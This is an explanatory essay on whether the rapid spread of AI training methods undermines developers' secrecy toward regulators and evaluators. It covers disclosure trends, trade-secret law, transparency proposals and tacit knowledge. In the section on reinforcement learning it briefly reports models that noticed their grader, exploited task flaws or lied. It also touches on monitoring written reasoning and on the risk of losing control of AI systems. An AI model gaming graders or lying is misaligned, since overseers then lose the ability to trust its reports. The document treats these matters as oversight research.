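# Does the fast spread of AI training methods make it pointless to hide them from overseers?

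## What a training recipe is and who asks to see it

A training recipe is the set of choices that produces an AI model: the network's architecture, the mix of data, the stages of training and their order, the reinforcement learning set-up, and many numerical settings. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish a good deal about how their models behave but very little about these choices, which they also withhold in large part from overseers. An overseer here means anyone outside the developer whose recognised task is to check it: a regulator, a government institute, an auditor or an independent evaluator. Developers' main reason for secrecy is that a leak would give their methods to rivals. Critics reply that rivals get the methods within months anyway, and that the secrecy mostly hurts oversight. Who is right depends partly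 on what a recipe contains and who would see it.

### How developers make a model, and what they publish

Work on a frontier model (one near the limit of current ability) starts with pretraining. Engineers choose an architecture, the layout of an artificial neural network, and fill it with random numbers called weights, or parameters. They adjust the weights over and over until the network is good at predicting the next token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Engineers have to decide how large the network should be, which texts to use and in what proportions, what to throw away, and how fast to adjust the weights.

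Developers publish an outline of this stage. European law requires a form on training data, and in OpenAI's, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company ticked the highest of three boxes for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". It named one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and described the sites it had crawled only by category (patent repositories, government resources, community sites). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has less than a page on training. It describes a "proprietary mix" of web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, and says Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Neither company gives the proportions or the filtering rules. They also say little about the network itself. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education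 company DeepLearning.AI on the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. OpenAI reports that experienced professionals created some of its training data to represent real office work, and that three of its earlier models generated more. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values it aims to instil through fine-tuning. The examples themselves, their number and their order in training stay private.

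Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. This is how current models learn to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in three short paragraphs, one of which only explains the comparison scores of earlier models. OpenAI states there that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but leaves out the tasks, graders and settings. Anthropic discloses somewhat more about what goes wrong at this stage, with several pages on models that noticed the grader, exploited flaws in a task or lied. An outsider could use those pages to learn what kinds of failure to look for, but not to rebuild the training run.

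At deployment the developer makes the model cheap enough to run for many users, adds filters against misuse, and sells access. Developers keep many of the cost-saving methods to themselves and give the public only a tick-box disclosure about the model's data, but they write at length about safety testing. Anthropic's card runs to more than 200 pages, nearly all of it on tests and their results. OpenAI reports that resistance to one kind of attack, hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

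### Insights, weights, data and know-how

A recipe bundles many separate ideas, some of them worth far more than others. The research organisation RAND has tried to define the valuable ones. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable, more efficient or easier to deploy. They sort insights into three classes by the point at which the technique does its work:

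- Training-time insights improve the model before or during its main training. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is the standard example: it lets a network weigh each word of a passage against the others.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.
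- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory.

All of these examples are now public, but that is only weak support for the critics of secrecy, because a technique that stayed secret could hardly appear in a published list.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave model weights and raw datasets out of their definition, which is useful because arguments about "leaks" often confuse these with methods. Weights are a file, and anyone who copies it and has the hardware can run the model that day. Data is the material the model was trained on. Written methods are the code, configuration files and internal documents that record what the engineers did with the data. Tacit know-how is the skill that people have from practice and cannot fully write down, such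 as a feel for when a training run is about to fail. One recipe can exist in code, in documents and in its developers' heads at the same time. An overseer who reads the documents gets the written methods, but not the weights, and only a little of the engineers' judgement.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often release the weights without the training recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines the documentation of 27 open-weight entries, each a single release or a group of variants documented together. The developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of them and access to the training code for none. The paper also scores 14 entries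 for fuller releases, including the OLMo and Marin models, whose developers released training code and described the data well enough for others to replicate it. Even without the recipe, someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods used to train it.

### Trade secrets

Developers can protect much of what they withhold, such as rules for filtering web pages, as trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, share two main conditions. The information must have commercial value because others in the trade do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. Its holder must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as limiting who can open a file and having staff sign confidentiality agreements. The holder does not have to register the information, and the protection has no fixed term.

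Trade secret law protects against theft and breach of confidence, which is narrower protection than a patent gives. A rival who develops the same method independently, or infers it by studying a product bought on the open market, has generally done nothing wrong. Once enough rivals have done so, the method is generally known and no longer qualifies as a trade secret. How fast methods spread therefore matters to the legal claim as well as the commercial one.

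A trade secret stays protected when its owner discloses it in confidence, which is why companies can share secrets with their contractors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered health and safety data that a pesticide maker had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that such data could remain the company's property after submission, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised by statute to keep confidential. It also observed that a company loses this right if it discloses the data to people who owe it no duty of confidence. A developer that shows its recipe to an overseer bound to secrecy therefore keeps its legal claim. It still has a practical reason to worry about leaks, because a rival that learned the recipe would still know it after a court awarded damages.

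### Who asks, and who would be told

Several groups ask for openness, but not all of them ask for the recipe. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) lists researchers who want to know why models behave as they do, customers who want assurance that a product does what its seller promises, copyright holders who want notice and payment, and regulators who want to protect the public while keeping markets competitive. A copyright holder, for example, cares about the list of sources and has little use for reinforcement learning settings. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that developers may defend limited transparency on grounds of safety, security or privacy.

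How much a disclosure exposes depends heavily on its audience. A developer might keep every copy of a document and let one overseer read it on the developer's premises, under a duty of confidence. It might send the document to several overseers, such as a regulator, a government institute and two evaluation firms, each with its own staff and computers to secure. Or it might publish the document, in which case every rival can read it and nobody can take it back. A developer can also combine these options through redaction, which means removing passages before a reader sees a report. Anthropic, for example, publishes its risk report in redacted form.

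Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a shift towards developers sharing information in private, which voluntary commitments and recent legislation also favour. The nonprofit objects that private disclosure alone cannot build public trust. But public documents let a checker verify only so much. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of what three leading developers publish about whether outsiders can monitor their models' written reasoning, recommends that evaluators working inside the companies or an independent verification body repeat the audit with deeper access.

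In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker privately first, and publishes after a delay that leaves time for a repair. Hall and colleagues offer the security field's experience as a guide for AI, but the custom carries over only in part. Publishing a software flaw becomes safe because the repair removes most of the danger, whereas a training recipe becomes less useful to competitors only with time, as they catch up or the method goes out of date.

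### How published training detail declined

Developers used to disclose more. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the dimensions of the network and the share of training text from each of five datasets. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld the architecture, size, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of this line of models, says such omissions make it harder for outsiders to reproduce or audit the work and give them less reason to trust comparisons between generations.

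The longest-running measure of the trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. The latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports an average score of about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Training data and training compute (the amount of computation used) were among the topics developers disclosed least about. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

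The 17-point fall overstates the change in behaviour. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the questions, making several harder, and added four companies that all scored below the average. Among companies scored in both years, Google lost 6 points and Anthropic 5, which harder questions alone could explain. Meta's loss of 29 and OpenAI's of 14 are more difficult to explain that way. Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

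Islam and Zaman avoid the problem of shifting questions by asking the same 24 questions, all about pretraining, of successive releases of open-weight and open-source models. In 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta named its data sources and their proportions for the first Llama model but gave no equivalent breakdown for the later ones in the study. The Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 6 out of 24 for three releases, then 5, 4 and 3. The questions leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could publish a detailed account of either without raising its score. Still, even among developers that release their weights, disclosure about pretraining fell more often than it rose.

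According to the diffusion argument, effective training methods reach a developer's rivals within months through departing staff, published papers and replication. Rivals would therefore learn little from an overseer's leak that they did not already know or would not soon find out. On this view, hiding the recipe from overseers protects little and prevents the people who check the most capable AI systems from knowing how developers built them.

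## The case that hiding recipes from overseers buys little

The diffusion argument runs in four steps:

1. Rivals get the methods within months, whether or not an overseer sees them.
2. A leak through an overseer can therefore only bring that date forward.
3. So the developer loses, at most, the months that remained.
4. Oversight gains more from seeing the recipe than the developer loses.

If rivals would pick up a method L months after its developer first used it, and an overseer leaks it after t months, the developer loses L − t months of exclusive use. If p is the extra chance of a leak that comes from telling the overseer, and v is the value of a month of exclusive use, the expected loss is p × v × (L − t). For example, if rivals would have a method after eight months anyway, and an overseer reads about it in month three and leaks it the same day, the developer loses five months of exclusive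 use. If telling the overseer added a one-in-twenty chance of that leak, the expected loss is a quarter of a month of exclusive use. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who accepts that methods spread quickly tends to accept the rest of the argument.

The calculation works only for methods that would eventually reach rivals. A recipe contains many methods, and if one of them would never have reached rivals, L and the loss are both unlimited. The calculation also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, though a month might matter far more at some times than at others.

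How fast methods spread and how much an overseer would learn from a recipe are questions of fact. But how heavily a company's lead should weigh against better-informed oversight is a value judgement, and two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about it.

People also draw two different conclusions from the argument. The strong claim is that secrecy protects nothing, which holds only if nearly everything of value in a recipe spreads fast. The weak claim is that secrecy protects something but does more harm than good. This claim can hold even if recipes spread slowly, as long as openness improves oversight enough, and it is the one that the leading advocates of openness make.

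### Whether secrets last

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* that he is sure no company will have a technology that no other company can get, mainly because researchers change labs so often. He expects budgets and hardware to set companies apart, since the ideas will not be proprietary. He gives the example of Kimi, a Chinese model with the same architecture as DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek describes its models in technical reports, so Kimi is poor evidence that ideas spread when a company tries to hide them.

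Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, agreed in the same conversation that ideas flow pretty freely, but thought that human effort and company culture were often the real bottleneck. If so, a rival with a leaked recipe would still have most of the work to do, and the leak would hurt the developer less than it seems. Neither speaker was talking about overseers.

Nicholas Caputo comes closer to the strong claim in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), which asks whether governments should restrict algorithmic breakthroughs as they restrict classified information and nuclear secrets. He doubts that such controls would work for long and thinks their drawbacks would probably outweigh their benefits, because ideas are hard to regulate, officials would struggle to know which ones to restrict, and the powers would invite abuse. His main evidence is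 DeepSeek's replication of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and had published little about how it worked when DeepSeek matched it with R1 in January 2025.

The four-month lag is counted from o1's release, but the work behind o1 began earlier. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), notes that it existed inside OpenAI, under the name Q*, by November 2023 at the latest. Counted from then, OpenAI had about fourteen months before R1 came out, though the true lag is somewhat shorter because DeepSeek must have used its method before releasing the result. An overseer who follows the research from the start, when a warning would be most useful, therefore learns of a recipe that will stay secret for more than a year, compared with perhaps four months for an overseer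 who first reads it on the day the model goes on sale.

Caputo also allows that classification might be necessary in some extremely narrow and dangerous domains. He is criticizing state control over who may share ideas, not a company's decision to hide its methods from its regulator. He also objects to making researchers register potential breakthroughs with the government, because he thinks this would burden innovation. The same objection could apply to a rule that required developers to hand over each new method.

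### What 2.5 months measures

Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to quantify the value of insiders' private knowledge. He imagines choosing between a job at a frontier company, with the private information an employee normally gets, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He then asks how large n must be for the two to be equally useful to him in making AI go well. In May 2026 his median guess was 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

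The figure measures how useful inside information is for safety work, not the diffusion lag. A company could hide a cheaper way to train its models for five years without adding to the figure, if the trick had no bearing on safety. An employee also learns only some of one company's secrets. The figure depends, too, on what the person already knows. Shlegeris talks to researchers at these companies all the time, hears the rumours, and now and then hears what sounds like an outright leak. A newly hired official at a regulator has none of these sources, so the crystal ball would probably have to see further for that official.

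The estimate gives mixed support to the diffusion argument. It fits the idea that companies hold few lasting secrets, and Shlegeris thinks they lack much "secret sauce", partly because open-weight models are not that far behind closed ones. But he adds in a footnote that developers probably trained the open-weight models with a good deal of distillation, that is, on the outputs of other models. Distillation can raise a model's scores without teaching its developer how the original was made, so a developer can be further behind in methods than its model's scores suggest.

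The bigger difficulty is with the last step, the claim that oversight gains more than the developer loses. If everything an insider learns gives a safety researcher ten weeks of foresight, then seeing the recipe helps that researcher rather little. Shlegeris ranks algorithms and architecture as historically the least important part of what insiders learn, and says that for now he knows enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions. Anyone who uses his number to argue that developers lose little by sharing secrets must also admit that overseers may gain little from them.

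He does not expect this to last. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, a company that is confident of its lead could keep its best models for internal use, and the gossip might stop. Two months would then bring far more progress than they do today. Secrecy would therefore harm outsiders more, but a leak would also harm the developer more, because each month of lead would be worth more. The change does not clearly favour either side.

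### What secrecy costs an overseer

Ajeya Cotra has experienced the drawbacks first-hand. She works at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and spent months on its Frontier Risk Report, which examines the risk that AI companies lose control of their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. In July 2026, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it hoped to publish was relevant to the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The team therefore had to outline its argument before it could write questions to get the information the argument needed.

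That was good enough for dangers somebody had already thought of. METR could ask, for instance, whether any model had an architecture that let it think in something other than readable language, and all four companies said no. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. An open question like that is useful because the person asking can't predict the answer, and an odd detail in it can start a new line of inquiry. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to a security audit in which the auditor never gets the building's blueprints and has to ask whether anyone knows of any doors that might be unlocked.

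Confidentiality did further damage. Until the companies finished their redactions, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. One employee, who had been testing systems inside a company, spent three weeks hiding what he knew from his own manager in meetings. Cotra reports that many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more of its peers.

These two problems need different solutions. Showing METR the recipe in confidence would let it ask its open question. It would not reduce the isolation of the people who read the answer, and might increase it, since a recipe is more sensitive than a questionnaire. Ending the isolation would require showing the material to many more people, and each added reader makes it more likely that a rival sees it too.

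Cotra does not name a danger that METR missed because it lacked a recipe. She could hardly do so, since she is complaining about things nobody knew to look for. Her account is good evidence that secrecy narrowed the inquiry, but it does not show how much risk went unnoticed as a result.

Cotra's view also doesn't support the strong claim. She thinks full openness about research would mean "essentially wiping out" intellectual property of enormous value and giving up a large part of the United States' lead over China. If rivals already had the methods, there would be nothing left to wipe out. She favours openness despite these losses, but doubts that companies or governments will accept them. She therefore expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, and is especially keen on evaluators who work inside the companies.

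### Keeping the public out and the rivals in

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that openness in AI development was bad for humanity because he worried it would set off a fierce race, which someone who cut corners on safety would win. He did policy research at OpenAI until 2024 and now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) ends badly. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

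He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so news of a breakthrough would not speed them up much. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is going on whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Secrecy would also leave very few people to catch mistakes. Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would stay silent for longer. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He estimates that openness would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking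 the developer's safety case, its argument that the system is safe enough.

The Manhattan Project is a good example of secrecy that shut out an overseer more effectively than a rival, but its secrets were still useful to the rival once it had them. Kokotajlo's premise is also narrower than the one the diffusion argument needs. He says foreign adversaries will very likely know what is happening even if they do not have the weights and code. But a government can know that a model exists, and roughly what it can do, without knowing how to train one like it.

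His 2025 proposal for what to publish was also narrower. He wanted companies to post the scores of their best internal models, publish and update their safety cases, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they were using internally. None of this requires companies to reveal their training recipes. He accepted that various bad actors would learn some things sooner, but argued that company leaders and the executive branch are prone to exaggerate this drawback, and judged that the benefits outweighed it. His argument is the weak claim applied to capabilities and safety arguments, but not yet to training methods.

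### Four regimes for a slowdown

Kokotajlo has come to demand more transparency from AI companies. In late 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he and the policy writer Dean Ball discussed a modest list: developers should disclose important new capabilities, the goals they train their models towards, and their safety cases, and the law should protect whistleblowers. By July 2026, in Axios' *First look*, he wanted companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check the companies' work.

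He was speaking about *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China agree on a slowdown each can verify, and put off superintelligence until 2040. Such a deal has to settle who may see how AI companies do their research, and the project compares four regimes for this.

| Regime | Who sees the training methods | What leaves the research site |
|---|---|---|
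| Total research transparency | The public | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, but not the weights or much of the training data |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers, and American and Chinese auditors on site | Reports that both sides approve, with redactions; weights, on their way to the data centres that serve customers; the researchers themselves |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or pass information out | Weights, on their way to the data centres that serve customers |
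| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | Nothing |

Under total research transparency, anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres, run experiments on half-trained models and request material from the companies' internal records. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out the weights. The public would get most of the recipe but not all of it, because some datasets and numerical settings would stay in a closed database that no person could read directly.

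The project recommends this regime over the other three. It considers protecting algorithms against the most capable state attackers "incredibly difficult", since a researcher can often memorise an advance and leave with it. To prevent that, the companies would have to isolate researchers and auditors on site, and then nobody outside could judge whether the auditors were doing their job.

Its main reason, though, is that it fears bad regulation more than it fears covert projects, which are secret efforts to build powerful AI outside the deal. Officials would have to decide which training methods are too dangerous to allow. Under today's secrecy, the only experts who know enough to advise them work for the regulated companies. The project thinks it would help to have rival companies check one another, but every company has a reason to oppose rules that bind the whole industry. If the research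 were public, any competent person could point out flaws in a safety case.

The project acknowledges that methods would reach covert projects under its scheme. It guesses, very roughly, that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% under algorithmic security. It also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the whole scheme. This is again the weak claim, since the project thinks secrecy protects something real but would give it up for better regulation.

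One of the project's other arguments depends on methods staying secret long enough to be worth racing for. The project describes algorithmic advantages as the companies' main protection against competitors, and predicts that publishing them would remove much of the incentive to race. Its example is a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers would regret that change because people can monitor written reasoning, but each company has a motive to explore it in case a competitor does so first. If everyone could see and copy the result at once, that motive would largely disappear. But if competitors already copied every method almost immediately, publishing the methods would do little to reduce the incentive to race.

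This argument also depends on competitors reading the recipe. The project itself says that if only government auditors could see the research, a company would still have reason to pursue the risky design, and perhaps to persuade the auditors that it was less dangerous than it sounded. So this part of the case supports publishing a recipe but gives no reason to show it to an overseer in confidence.

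Publication would also help laggards catch up, and people disagree about whether that would be good. In a long interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said he wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier, because he thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control the most powerful AI. A developer would see the same outcome as the loss it had feared. This disagreement is about values, so better measurements of how fast methods spread would not settle it.

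The project makes this recommendation for a world in which Plan A is in force, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the project's authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The plan's main remedy for leaks is to slow the discovery of new methods, so that there is less to leak. No such slowdown is in place today, so a developer that published its recipe now would bear the harm without the remedy. With or without a treaty, regulators must rely on the people they are supposed to check as long as only company staff know how the companies train their models.

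## The case that recipes stay worth protecting

Even if most of a developer's methods will reach rivals within months, it can still have something to protect. Parts of a recipe may spread much more slowly than others, a difference the diffusion argument leaves out. A company may have a small, valuable idea that nobody outside has had yet. It also employs people whose skill took years to build, and a rival with every document they ever wrote might still train a worse model.

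### Small secrets with large effects

A RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists six properties of an algorithmic insight that affect how exposed it is and how much a rival would gain from it.

| Property | What to ask about the insight | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | One person can memorise a trick of a few lines, but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands |
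| Access | How many staff need it for their work? | Each of them could pass it on |
| Medium | Does it exist in documents, code, weights, slides or only in people's heads? | Each form needs its own protection |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from how the model behaves? | Rivals can start to imitate a visible idea as soon as the model is out |
| Transferability | Does it work for other models, hardware and tasks? | More rivals can use it |
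| Shelf life | How long until someone finds the same thing, or something better? | The advantage may last weeks or years |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. A long, complicated method is hard to leak, but a valuable insight can be compact. The transformer's attention mechanism, for example, changed the whole field, and participants in RAND's expert workshop thought an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An overseer's report could therefore be short and fairly untechnical and still reveal something of great value.

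A rival that steals a model's weights gets only that model, which newer ones will soon overtake. A training insight doesn't give the rival a model to run, but it helps with every model the rival trains from then on. In a hypothetical example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before researchers published it could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable. But a training method is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, unless they can sell it to someone who has them.

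Even a method that rivals would never have found loses its value when something better replaces it, so a leak makes the developer lose its advantage only for the months until then. RAND's researchers don't say how many months that is for today's secrets. They don't try to measure the harm from any particular leak, and they take no side on which insights developers should share. They call it highly contested whether society gains or loses when broad improvements in AI spread. Their work supports the claim that a valuable secret can be easy to pass on, but not the claim that developers now hold many such secrets.

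Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known source for the view that training recipes are still worth protecting. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and wanted the US government to do more to help defend companies like his.

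The figure is plausible. If a training run costs a billion dollars, a change that saves a tenth of the computation is worth $100 million, and it saves money again on the next run. Such a secret can also put a company months ahead of its rivals. Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which means it halves about every six months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computation needed halved about every eight months. At those rates, a secret that halves training costs is worth six to eight months of the whole field's progress. A rival without it can't catch up by improving at the usual pace, because the company that has the secret is improving too. The gap closes when the rival finds the trick or the trick goes out of date.

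Amodei is hardly neutral, since he runs a company that gains from secrecy. Some of what he said at the same event also supports the opposing case. He said that OpenAI had produced the first reasoning models within the previous six months, and that Anthropic had already made some of its own. He was also worried that DeepSeek could now produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies, which suggests that a capable rival may discover many secrets independently. Reasoning models might have spread quickly partly because anyone who used one could see that it worked through a problem before answering, whereas a cheaper way to train the same model would have left no such clue.

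People with no stake in a developer's profits also worry about leaks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe by default. Their list of open questions includes how developers can secure their algorithmic secrets, how governments could promote this, and what kinds of transparency governments should have into private AI development. They evidently think a developer can tell a government about a secret while keeping it from the rest of the world.

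### How hard the companies guard them

AI companies have been spending more on security, which is some evidence that they think their secrets are worth protecting. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs also counted 22 such hires at OpenAI in 2026, up from nine the year before. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at up to $275,000 a year. It now asks for eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers up to $500,000 before shares and bonuses.

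*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta bars other employees from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market listing documents that it expects people to keep applying for its jobs under false identities. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI led researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can see.

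This shows that the companies think they have something worth stealing, but not that they expect their training methods to stay valuable for years. The same guards also protect weights, unreleased products and executives' conversations. Huxiu puts most of the salaries between $200,000 and $500,000, so even at the top of that range Anthropic's 33 recruits would cost $16.5 million a year, about a sixth of what Amodei thinks a single secret can be worth. A company might well pay that to protect a lead of a few months.

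A company that expected its secrets to last would have reason to accept much more inconvenience to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection. The third, which they think a recognisable company could probably reach, is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. It includes screening new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour and dividing sensitive work into compartments. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk, measures that mostly match that level. To stop the leading state agencies, a company would also have to restrict foreign travel, working from home and what its researchers may publish. RAND's experts disagreed about whether these restrictions would be worth the loss of productivity.

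### Skill that papers do not carry

A company that loses its written methods may still keep its lead, because some of its knowledge is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who call knowledge tacit if it "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An overseer can ask for knowledge that people haven't written down, but not for knowledge that they can't write down.

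The classic case is the TEA laser, a new kind of high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory got working in 1968 and kept classified for two years. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) conducted in-depth interviews with staff at seven British laboratories that had built one, or were trying to, by the summer of 1971. He later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it.

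In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave one reason for the failures. People who worked from a circuit diagram put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw that the capacitor had to sit close to the electrode, on a metal frame built to hold it there.

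Some of this knowledge was withheld rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to show you had built the device, but never enough for anyone else to build it. So the early papers failed partly because their authors held things back, and an honest report to an overseer would have contained more. But the builders could not have reported some things, because they didn't know them. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. Another laboratory found them impossible to make. Meanwhile, a third had succeeded completely with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

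Lacking this kind of knowledge can hold people up for a long time. Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that nobody in the West managed to repeat the measurements until 1999, some 20 years later. He blames at least part of the delay on missing tacit knowledge. According to an editorial in Nature, one difficulty was that the thread holding the crystal needed a little grease. A translated Russian paper mentioned a fatty film but not its source. After years of trying lubricants, the Western researchers learned that one of the Russians would sometimes run the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

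Nuclear weapons are a more serious example. Before the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, guessed that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who wrote that chapter together, interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers at the laboratories used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed human judgement.

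The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet designers set out to copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that this took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay can't be put down to missing skill alone. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds the case of Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests were embarrassing failures. They had also chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, which would have made failure more likely anyway.

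Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for designing a weapon than for building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and gave them only unclassified sources. They produced a design but did not build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves warn against overstating the importance of tacit knowledge. Newcomers can judge from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, and people can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian industry. Both points apply more strongly to AI, since the rivals a developer fears most already train large models.

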